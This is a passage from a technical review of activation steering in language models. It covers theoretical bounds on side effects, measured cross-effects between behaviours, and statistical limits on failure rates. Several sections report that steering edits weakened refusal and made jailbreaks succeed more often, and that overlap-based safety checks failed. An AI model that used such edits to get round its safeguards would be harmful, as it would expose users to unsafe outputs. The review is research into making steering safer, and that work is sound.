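| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81.0%) | 2.75 (76.6%) | 2.11 (74.5%) |
| Best of the five in each case | 1.25 (63.5%) | 1.64 (64.3%) | 1.49 (66.9%) |
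| Steering along q | 1.30 (80.1%) | 1.79 (70.3%) | 2.45 (86.7%) |

This is a consistent improvement in the median, although CAA still did better in about three cases out of ten. The comparison also excludes cases where a method failed to reach the target. ActAdd reached only 13% of targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, and steering along q reached 23% to 36% on Qwen, depending on the layer.

The tested edits don't follow the optimal direction because moving along it can change the concept very slowly. Wang and colleagues instead fix the cosine between the edit and q at 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models, and use G only to choose the rest of the direction. In the two-dimensional example, a cosine of 0.5 gives an edit of (−0.37, 1.37). Its damage is 1.20, three times the optimum and almost twice the damage from moving along q. On the 8B models, the calculated optimum had a median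 cosine of 0.68 to 0.87 with q, so the actual edits turned further away from q than the optimum.

FishBack's advantage nearly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the 8B models. Only 1 of 18 comparisons was significant at layer 24 of Llama, and 2 of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen. But on GPT-2 Small, the share of significant comparisons rose with depth, from 10 of 16 at layer 3 to 18 of 18 at layer 11.

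Wang and colleagues attribute the late-layer result to the condition number κ of G, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, but κ doesn't explain the result on Llama. They prove that steering along q does at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ) times the collateral damage of the optimum, so a lower κ leaves less to gain. In the example, κ is 4 and the damage ratio reaches its ceiling of 1.56. On Llama, κ was about 4,000 at layer 16, where 10 of 18 comparisons were significant, and 3,900 at layer 24. The ceiling is close to 1,000 at both layers, far above any gain in the table. The fixed cosine of 0.5 may partly explain the late-layer result, because the calculated optimum lay closest to q at the late layers.

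FishBack also gives a radius within which the neglected terms are at most a fraction η of the quadratic cost. If those terms never exceed C‖δh‖³ and m is the smallest eigenvalue of G among the directions in use, the radius is ηm/(2C). In 900 cases on a synthetic softmax model, the steps exceeded this radius by median factors of 82 to 1,183, depending on the configuration. The chosen direction still had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact optimum, so a direction can evidently be good well outside the radius within which the theorem controls its cost. Wang and colleagues announce a check of the quadratic approximation on real models but don't report one.

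### A strength limit that includes the remainder

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, steer models towards shorter written reasoning and derive a maximum strength γ from a limit on the KL divergence. They start from

KL ≤ ¼‖Δz‖²

where Δz is the vector of logit changes. This follows from the w²/8 bound in the previous section, since the gap w between the largest and smallest entries of a vector is at most √2 times its length.

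Suppose the steering vector has length 1. Let a be the length of the logit change per unit of strength at the starting point, and let L limit how fast the Jacobian changes along the path. Then Δz is at most aγ + ½Lγ² long, and

KL ≤ ¼(aγ + ½Lγ²)²

With a = L = 1 and a KL budget of 0.001, the largest permitted γ is 0.061. The paper's formula, which solves a cubic equation and applies a safety factor, gives 0.060.

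This bound holds if a and L are correct for the activation being edited. Azizi and colleagues estimate them from 50 activations, using the median for a and the 95th percentile for L. Half of those activations therefore have a slope at least as steep as the one used in the formula. At twice the median slope, the divergence could be about four times the budget. They also measure curvature only at the 50 points, but the bound requires the maximum curvature along the whole path.

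The budget applies to each token. Over 600 tokens, a limit of 0.001 nats per token allows 0.6 nats in total. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a behaviour could then change by up to 55 percentage points. In the experiments, steering shortened the reasoning by up to 67% without reducing accuracy.

### The steering Hessian

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, studies how curvature varies with direction. It defines a loss that is low when the steered model gives high probability to a chosen first token, such as "I" for a refusal. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over prompts. One part has the same form as FishBack's G, and the other comes from the curvature of the later layers.

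Its condition number ranged from 50 to 3,727 across 36 combinations of three models, four behaviours and three layers. The true values could be much higher, because the iterative method used to calculate these figures ran for only 40 steps. In one test, the condition number rose from 766 with 20 steps to 1,488 with 80, because more steps uncovered smaller eigenvalues.

Azizi and colleagues call the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues sharp directions. They remove the steering vector's components along the 15 sharpest, which held 1% to 5% of its squared length. If the removed share is ε, the loss changes by at most

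‖Pg‖√ε‖v‖ + ½|λ₁|ε‖v‖² + O(ε^1.5)

where Pg is the part of the loss gradient in the sharp directions and λ₁ is the eigenvalue largest in size. The first two terms come from a second-order Taylor expansion, since the removed piece has length √ε‖v‖. The last term is a remainder of unknown size. At ε = 0.04, ε^1.5 is only 0.008, but the remainder also contains ‖v‖³. For a vector of length 10, the product is 8, still to be multiplied by an unknown constant that reflects the third derivatives.

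Even with a known remainder, this would bound only the removal's effect on the target token's loss, not side effects on other behaviours.

The paper also states that removal reduces the curvature along the steering vector by a factor of at least |λ₁|/|λ₁₆|, which has a median of 4. But that ratio compares the upper limits on curvature before and after removal, and the original vector's curvature may be far below its limit. Removal can even increase the curvature. If 5% of a vector's squared length lies along an eigenvalue of −4 and the rest along an eigenvalue of 1, its curvature is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 before removal and 1 after.

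The bounds treat the Hessian as known, but Azizi and colleagues estimate it from 12 prompts, so the estimate can miss directions that are sharp only on other kinds of prompt. They also state the bounds only for strength 1 but generate text at strengths 3 and 5. Because the Hessian depends on derivatives at the steered activation, which moves as the strength changes, a change in strength may not multiply all the eigenvalues by the same factor, as they argue it does.

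Removing the sharp components improved scores for the target behaviour in all 25 text-generation tests. On Llama at strength 3, it also reduced the divergence from the unsteered model, which had been about 19 nats per token, by a factor of three to four. A divergence that large is well outside the range where any small-edit approximation applies, so the Taylor argument alone can't explain the improvement.

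### A largest safe step

The LessWrong post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* proposes a limit for each input and direction. Let a, b and c be the first three derivatives of the next-token loss along the direction. A step of size α then changes the loss by approximately aα + ½bα² + cα³/6. The post counts a step as safe if the sizes of the second and third terms add up to at most a fraction τ of the first. The largest such step is

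α = (√(9b² + 24τ|a||c|) − 3|b|) / (2|c|)

With a = 1, b = 2, c = 6 and τ = 0.5, this is 0.37.

The formula can't limit higher-order terms because three derivatives at one point don't determine them. Adding 100α⁴ to the loss leaves a, b and c unchanged, but this term contributes 1.8 at the step the formula gives as safe, about five times the linear effect. The post acknowledges this limitation. A real bound would need a maximum for the fourth derivative over the whole step.

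The formula was still informative on eight small language models. Its correlation with the measured range of linear behaviour ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across the models. At a multiplier of 1, the effect was no longer close to linear on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method.

However, a linear effect can still be harmful. In a test of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, the usual fixed multiplier was 3 to 54 times the safe step, depending on τ. It removed the knowledge and kept general ability above the required minimum. At every τ tested, choosing the strength with the formula removed less of the knowledge and still pushed general ability below the minimum.

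### First-order steering

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) use a Taylor expansion to replace a change in the model's weights with a steering vector. They train one small weight update, called a LoRA adapter, for each behaviour. The steering vector for a behaviour is the derivative of the hidden activation with respect to that adapter's strength, taken with all adapter strengths at zero and averaged over a set of inputs.

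This introduces two errors. Ignoring the higher-order effects of the adapters gives an error of at most

½‖s‖² Σᵢ max‖Hᵢ‖

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of coordinate i with respect to s, and the maximum covers all strengths on the line from 0 to s. Using one average derivative for every input adds an error whose mean square, per unit of strength, is at most D²Q²/2. Here D is the largest distance between two activations in the sample, and Q limits how fast the derivative changes from one activation to another. No two derivatives can then differ by more than DQ, and the mean squared distance from an average is half the mean squared distance between pairs.

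Both bounds assume that the layers are smooth and that the maximum derivatives over an entire region are known. The second bound covers only the sampled inputs. When combining the adapters, Kunda and colleagues penalize easier-to-compute approximations of the derivatives rather than computing the maxima.

The first bound is also looser than necessary, because it adds up the errors of the coordinates as if they all pointed the same way. With 4,096 coordinates, two adapters at full strength and every ‖Hᵢ‖ at most 0.01, it gives a limit of 41 on the error. But each coordinate can be off by at most 0.01, so the error vector is at most 0.64 long.

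In tests on three models, steering vectors made this way produced the intended writing styles 46% of the time, compared with 30% for the best existing method. But the theory bounds only the distance between the steered activation and the activation of the model with adapters, and a perfect match would also reproduce the adapters' side effects.

### Control methods

Methods from control theory treat a model's layers as steps in time and choose an edit at each step to keep some quantity near a target, and their guarantees apply to that quantity.

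LiSeCo, by Cheng and Alonso, moves activations into safe sets learned in advance, according to Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. If the safe set contains every activation whose reading on a linear probe w is at most t, the smallest sufficient edit is

h' = h − max(0, ⟨w, h⟩ − t)w

This guarantees that the probe's reading is at most t at the edited layer. The text may still be unsafe, since the probe may miss some unwanted content. The guarantee also doesn't protect features that overlap with w.

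PID steering computes each edit from the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. In a stable system that behaves the same way at every step, the accumulated term eventually removes a constant error in the tracked quantity. This guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a language model, which has only a few dozen layers that each behave differently. Skifstad and colleagues add that the existing method computes its control signals in advance, so it can't react to errors on a particular prompt.

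Their own method, A-LQR, uses linear-quadratic control, which minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations from a target and squared edit sizes. For a linear system, the solution is exact. Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer by its Jacobian Aₖ at the average activation for prompts with the desired behaviour. If δₖ is the deviation from that average and Kₖ is the matrix that turns deviations into corrections, then

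‖δₖ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖(Aₖ − Kₖ)δₖ‖ + ½Lₖ‖δₖ‖² + ‖eₖ‖

The second term bounds the Taylor remainder. The error eₖ arises because the averages at successive layers don't exactly follow the model's computation. Their theorem carries these errors through the layers.

Whether the deviation is guaranteed to shrink depends on its initial size. Suppose each layer halves the deviation, apart from the remainder, and that Lₖ is 0.1 and eₖ is zero. If the deviation starts at 2, the bound falls to 1.2 after one layer and 0.67 after two. If it starts at 20, the bound rises to 30 and then 60. In this example, only deviations that start below 10 are certain to shrink.

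A small tracking error can also come with high collateral damage. If δₖ were zero for every prompt, all prompts would have the same activation, and the information that distinguishes them would be lost. A-LQR doesn't go that far, because it responds only to one feature's reading. But the theorem assumes a response to the whole deviation, so it doesn't directly cover the method that Skifstad and colleagues use for steering.

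A second result bounds the error in the feature's reading. It holds as stated only if the average activation already has the target reading. Otherwise, the difference between the two readings must be added to the bound. To test the main bound, Skifstad and colleagues estimated Lₖ as the largest value in a sample. The bound held at every layer of Gemma-2-2B in ten runs, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it holds for other prompts.

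They also compared 50 Jacobians per layer to check whether one linear approximation could serve many prompts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, unrelated prompts scored about 0.8 in the early and late layers and lower in between. However, the score compares only the Jacobians' output directions, not which input directions affect the output. A matrix that sends (x, y) to (x, 0) and one that sends it to (y, 0) get a perfect score of 1, although an edit along the first axis changes only the first matrix's output. High scores therefore don't establish that the same edit has similar effects on different prompts.

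A-LQR cut the share of toxic outputs from 3–5% to about 0.2% or less on the four models in the main results. Its side effects varied. Steering Qwen-2.5-14B towards truthful answers raised the share of true answers from 55% to 81% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 71.7%. Llama-3-8B's MMLU accuracy stayed at about 65% on the same task.

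## Measured side effects against what the bounds predict

The overlap between two directions determines how an edit along one changes the reading of the other at the edited layer. Ong and colleagues tested whether it also predicts changes in the finished text, using Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B and 67 behaviours that range from asking clarifying questions to refusing borderline requests.

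### The cross-effect matrix

For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues took about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and used the average difference in activations as the steering direction. They added this direction at one middle layer at five strengths, and sampled four responses to each of 96 prompts at each strength. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Entry M_ij of the cross-effect matrix is the average slope of behaviour j's score against the strength of steering towards behaviour i. Each matrix took about 128,000 responses.

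Steering reliably changed 52 target behaviours on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. For these, 33% to 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median significant side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 over the full range of steering strengths. On Gemma-3-4B, the largest side effect came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised the score for initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09.

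Even a short edit can have many side effects. Ong and colleagues used only strengths at which the text stayed fluent, so their longest edits were 6% and 10% of the length of a typical activation on the two Gemma models, and 80% on Qwen.

Most of the side effects follow a few patterns. One pattern, a shift between terse and elaborate answers, explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. A measure that counts patterns of comparable size gives about five, compared with 23 to 26 when the entries are shuffled.

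Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 on average, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This is expected geometrically, since a random direction in thousands of dimensions has little overlap with any given feature. However, the test covered only six entries of the matrix and one random seed, and it included no jailbreaks. Rare failures can also occur despite an average this small. If a refusal score fell from 4 to 1 on one response in 400, the average would change by only 0.0075. *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors meant to improve truthfulness or reasoning can weaken safety behaviour, and the near-zero average doesn't rule out the same for random directions.

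### Why overlap fails as a predictor

Overlap is symmetric, so overlap alone cannot explain why steering towards A sometimes increases B while steering towards B decreases A. Among pairs with two significant effects, Ong and colleagues found that 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs (39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen). On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A stricter test that required both signs to be reliable confirmed all 39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 testable pairs on Gemma-3-12B and 46 of the 53 on Qwen.

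Suppose steering towards A changes B by 0.4, and steering towards B changes A by −0.2. A symmetric measure gives the same prediction for both effects, so it can't get both signs right. The prediction with the lowest total squared error is 0.1, which is off by 0.3 in each case.

Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. A symmetric measure can match only the symmetric part. In the measured matrices, the antisymmetric part makes up 35% to 41% of the sum of squares, so no symmetric measure could explain more than about 59% to 65% of the variance. Overlap explained only 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance for held-out behaviours on the three models, and the best variant Ong and colleagues tried explained 23%, so asymmetry accounts for only part of the failure.

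Side effects can be asymmetric even when the two directions are orthogonal and the layers after the edit are linear. Suppose those layers turn (x, y) into (x + 0.5y, y − 0.5x). Adding 1 along the first axis lowers the second reading by 0.5, but adding 1 along the second axis raises the first reading by 0.5. The effects differ because the Jacobian isn't symmetric.

Overlap with a refusal direction, a common safety check, also performed poorly in Ong and colleagues' tests. Across steering vectors, its correlation with the measured change in refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and no 95% interval extended above 0.19. By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, and attributes this to overlap with a refusal subspace. The two results may be compatible, because Ong and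 colleagues used a single refusal direction and no jailbreaks. But low overlap with one refusal direction is not enough to call an edit safe.

### Forecasting with a linear map

Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast side effects from unsteered text alone, using between 1,288 and 2,039 responses per model:

1. Fit a matrix W by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to predict the activation four to five layers after the edit from the activation at the edited layer.
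2. For each behaviour j, fit a linear probe r_j that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
3. Forecast the effect of steering along v_i on behaviour j as ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩.

The forecast isn't symmetric, because v_i and r_j play different roles and W need not be symmetric. W resembles an average Jacobian, but it is based on correlations. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value in ordinary text, and only the first affects later layers. With a small penalty, ridge regression gives each coordinate half the weight. It then predicts half the true effect for an edit to the first coordinate, and predicts an effect for an edit to the second when there is none.

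The next table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for steering vectors left out of the fit. Rank correlation compares only the order of the effects.

| Prediction from | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Propagation map W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Actual change in the later activation | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
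| Actual change, with refitted probes | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The map does better than overlap, but its correlations are modest. Replacing its prediction with the actual change in the later activation hardly helps, so most of the remaining error comes from the probes. They detect a behaviour in ordinary text but may not measure what causes the model to produce it. Refitting the probes to measured side effects roughly doubles the correlation on two of the models, but requires steering the model first. A bound on the readings of probes like these at a later layer could therefore be exact and still miss much of the change in behaviour.

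For the tenth of side effects that the map predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Overlap got the sign right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods is too small to distinguish from zero. The map has the advantage of covering behaviours that have no reliable steering direction, but its top tenth included only 18% to 23% of the side effects that were actually largest. Looking up which behaviours had changed most under other steering vectors was a better way to find the ones that would change most.

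Geometry was more useful for predicting the overall size of a vector's side effects. The length of Wv_i had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with their average size. Steering strength could explain part of this, as it could for the correlation that Nguyen and colleagues report. When Ong and colleagues controlled for strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer significant.

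All these results depend on the judge, because its scores were used both to train the probes and to measure the side effects. A second judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, agreed closely on a sample, with a rank correlation of 0.93. One of the researchers also rated responses for 15 behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model but without seeing the judge's scores. These ratings reached the planned minimum correlation of 0.70 with the judge's scores for only four behaviours. The matrix is therefore good evidence that steering changes how these judges score text, but weaker evidence about how people would rate the same text.

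### Orthogonal edits and jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and their experiments test an exact guarantee more directly. One of their five methods, PartialOR, makes the steering direction orthogonal to a direction for refusing harmful requests, then ablates the resulting steering direction. By the identity for ablation, this leaves the refusal reading exactly unchanged at the edited layer.

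The table gives safety scores before and after PartialOR, based on a classifier that detects harmful content. A score of 100 is the safest.

| Model | Harmful requests | Same requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

Despite the guarantee, jailbreaks worked better on all four models. The other methods also lowered the jailbreak scores, by 5 to 30 points. Orthogonal directions can interfere in later layers, which may explain part of this.

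Goyal and Daumé suggest another cause. They found that jailbreaks in Qwen moved the activations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones. If two prompts had identical activations at the edited layer, any edit computed from those activations would change both identically, so making the model more compliant on one would also affect the other. But the evidence is a plot of only two principal components, and the prompts might still be easy to separate along other directions.

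The problem also occurs outside refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on the text supplied with a question when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models still answered accurately when given no text, but irrelevant text misled them more often.

### Limits on average divergence

A limit on KL divergence constrains behaviour more directly than a limit on readings does. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used one to choose edits meant to make three models refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. By default, they rejected any combination of layer and strength whose average KL divergence, measured on the next token after harmless instructions, exceeded 0.1 nats. They then measured the side effects on 18 datasets.

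By Pinsker's inequality, a limit of 0.1 nats still allows the probability of a given set of next tokens to change by up to 22 percentage points on average. The limit also doesn't cover later tokens or other kinds of prompt. Removing it often more than doubled the side effects, so it did help. Still, Siu and colleagues report losses of up to 76% on social behaviours, such as avoiding flattery, and up to 26% on moral judgement after edits that suppressed refusal. Edits meant to reduce hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right on one model and 28% to the left on another. Reasoning scores changed little, so testing only general ability would have missed most of these effects.

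On Llama-3.1-8B, two methods meant to reduce unsupported claims had opposite effects on another kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts the supplied text. A bound therefore has to be stated for a particular edit rather than for "steering against hallucination" in general.

Siu and colleagues summarise side effects as the root-mean-square change over all non-target datasets, which can understate a large drop on one of them. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering fine-tuned models against stereotypes mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and that this did not show in the aggregate scores.

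### Side effects that rise and then fall

Stronger steering doesn't always make a side effect larger. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove this for a simplified model whose logits are a linear function of the activation. They also assume that each context and each token belongs to one concept, and that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly.

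In this model, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) measures how much more likely z is after the contexts that express the target concept than after the contrasting ones. The logarithm of the token's probability changes at the rate

M(z) − (average of M under the current probabilities)

As α grows, tokens with higher M gain probability, so the average M rises. A token gains probability until the average passes its M, then loses it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability, and those with the lowest M always lose it.

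Safe results at two steering strengths don't establish that the strengths in between are safe. Suppose three tokens have M values of 2, 1 and 0 and initial probabilities of 1%, 19% and 80%. At strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 5, the second token's probability is 37%, 51%, 44% and 11%. If that token were harmful, a test only at strength 5 would suggest that steering had made the model safer, although at strength 2 the token was more than twice as likely as without steering.

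Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that off-target tokens peak at lower strengths than target tokens. Under the theorem's formula, the probability of an off-target concept tends to zero at very large strengths if the concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M. In the accompanying explanation, they write that the probability returns to its original value, which contradicts the formula.

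For small α, the model's loss increases by approximately α²/2 times the variance of M, averaged over contexts. Because the model has learned the probabilities perfectly, this increase equals the KL divergence, so the approximation is the same second-order term that FishBack uses. In the example, this term gives 0.09 at strength 1 and 0.84 at strength 3, compared with true values of 0.12 and 1.53.

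There is no term proportional to α, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance. That holds in a perfectly trained model, where no change can reduce the loss. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that some weak edits to real models improved scores unrelated to the target, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains. Effects proportional to α would produce this pattern. Stronger steering usually did more harm. In their tests on two Gemma 2 models, if an activation method changed the target behaviour more than a prompt did, it also caused more side effects overall.

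When the steering strength α is very large, normalisation makes the logits of a real transformer depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt. The loss then levels off, whereas the quadratic estimate and the Lipschitz bounds keep growing with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed the rise and fall of individual token probabilities, the locally quadratic loss and the plateau in eleven language models. The share of responses expressing the target concept mostly followed the predicted S-shaped curve, except in some cases where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

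### What sampling can prove

Testing the edited model gives a guarantee about the finished text without any assumptions about features or layers. Suppose the edited model fails on an unknown share p of the prompts it will receive. The probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is just under 0.1%. A particular prompt could still cause a catastrophic failure. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts would produce about 1,000 failures.

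When some tests fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact upper limit on the failure rate. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes this limit as the largest error rate consistent with the number of errors observed. In 3,000 tests, one failure raises the limit to about 0.16% and two raise it to 0.21%. *CORE-RL* (2026) warns against using the usual normal approximation for rates near zero. With no failures in ten tests, that approximation gives an upper limit of zero, while the exact limit is 26%.

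*Available Guardrails* also shows how to calculate the chance of passing before running any tests. An edit with a true failure rate of 0.05% meets the 0.1% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. With 10,000 tests, up to four failures are allowed, and the chance of passing rises to 44%.

Some failures may be unrelated to the edit. To measure collateral damage alone, one can run every prompt with and without the edit and count only the cases where the unedited model succeeds and the edited one fails.

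### When the limit holds

The tests must be independent draws from the prompts the model will receive. Goyal and Daumé combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests to make 2,500 test prompts. If a model had resisted all of them, the formula would give a limit of 0.12%. But if success depended only on the jailbreak, the test would contain only 25 independent cases, and the limit would be 11%. Even that limit assumes future jailbreaks come from the same distribution, which may not hold if attackers invent new ones.

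A change of language alone can invalidate the limit. Yang and colleagues built steering vectors from English examples and then tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For difference-in-means steering on Gemma-2-2B, the gain in the target concept stayed at 0.31 on a two-point scale, while the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance fell more in the new languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods they compared, which include prompting and fine-tuning.

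The edit must also stay fixed, including its direction, layer and strength. Side effects can rise and fall with strength, so a result at one strength doesn't carry over to another. Choosing the best of several edits on the same test prompts also makes the limit too optimistic, because the chosen edit may have done well by chance. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for a similar choice, among N candidate prompts, by dividing the permitted error probability by N.

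The same correction works for many behaviours. For the limits on all 67 behaviours to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs an error probability of 0.05/67. If a behaviour shows no failures in n tests, its limit is about 7.2/n, so 3,000 tests give a limit of 0.24%, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 7,200. The same set of responses can be used to test every behaviour, and failures don't need to be independent across behaviours. Correcting for many behaviours therefore takes fairly few extra tests, as long as someone has listed the behaviours to test.

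The measure of failure has to be reliable too. If a judge detects only 60% of failures, detecting none in 3,000 prompts supports an upper limit of 0.17% on the failure rate, rather than 0.1%. Estimating the judge's detection rate requires correctly labelled examples, and human agreement on the behaviours Ong and colleagues studied was too uneven to assume the labels would be correct.

### Conformal guarantees

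Conformal methods use a calibration sample to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate α on new cases. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) applies one to robots that follow language instructions, where steering means changing the instruction. A learned score predicts whether the change will help. The method sorts the scores of m calibration cases in which the change did harm, and uses the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 such cases and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. A new harmful case is equally likely to rank in any of 100 positions among them, so its score exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

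The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) relies on the same assumption to limit how often a method intervenes during token selection on safe prompts.

No one seems to have published a conformal guarantee for the side effects of activation editing, but a conformal argument could limit how many harmless prompts an edit affects. Suppose a probe scores the unedited activations of 999 harmless prompts, and the edit runs only on prompts that score above the 990th smallest. A new harmless prompt from the same source then has at most a 1% chance of being edited, and if it isn't edited, the output doesn't change. Unlike AlphaSteer's null-space constraint, this guarantee would cover new prompts. It would not limit the damage to harmless prompts that are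 edited, or ensure that the edit runs on the prompts that need it.

Two existing methods provide parts of such a system. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (2025) sets a threshold in activation space and steers only when needed, but it chooses the steering strength to reduce error on its own data, which does not by itself guarantee anything about new prompts. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses conformal methods to calibrate probes that predict a model's behaviour before it generates any text. Such a probe could warn of side effects, but it would need calibration on edited activations, because edited and unedited activations are not exchangeable.
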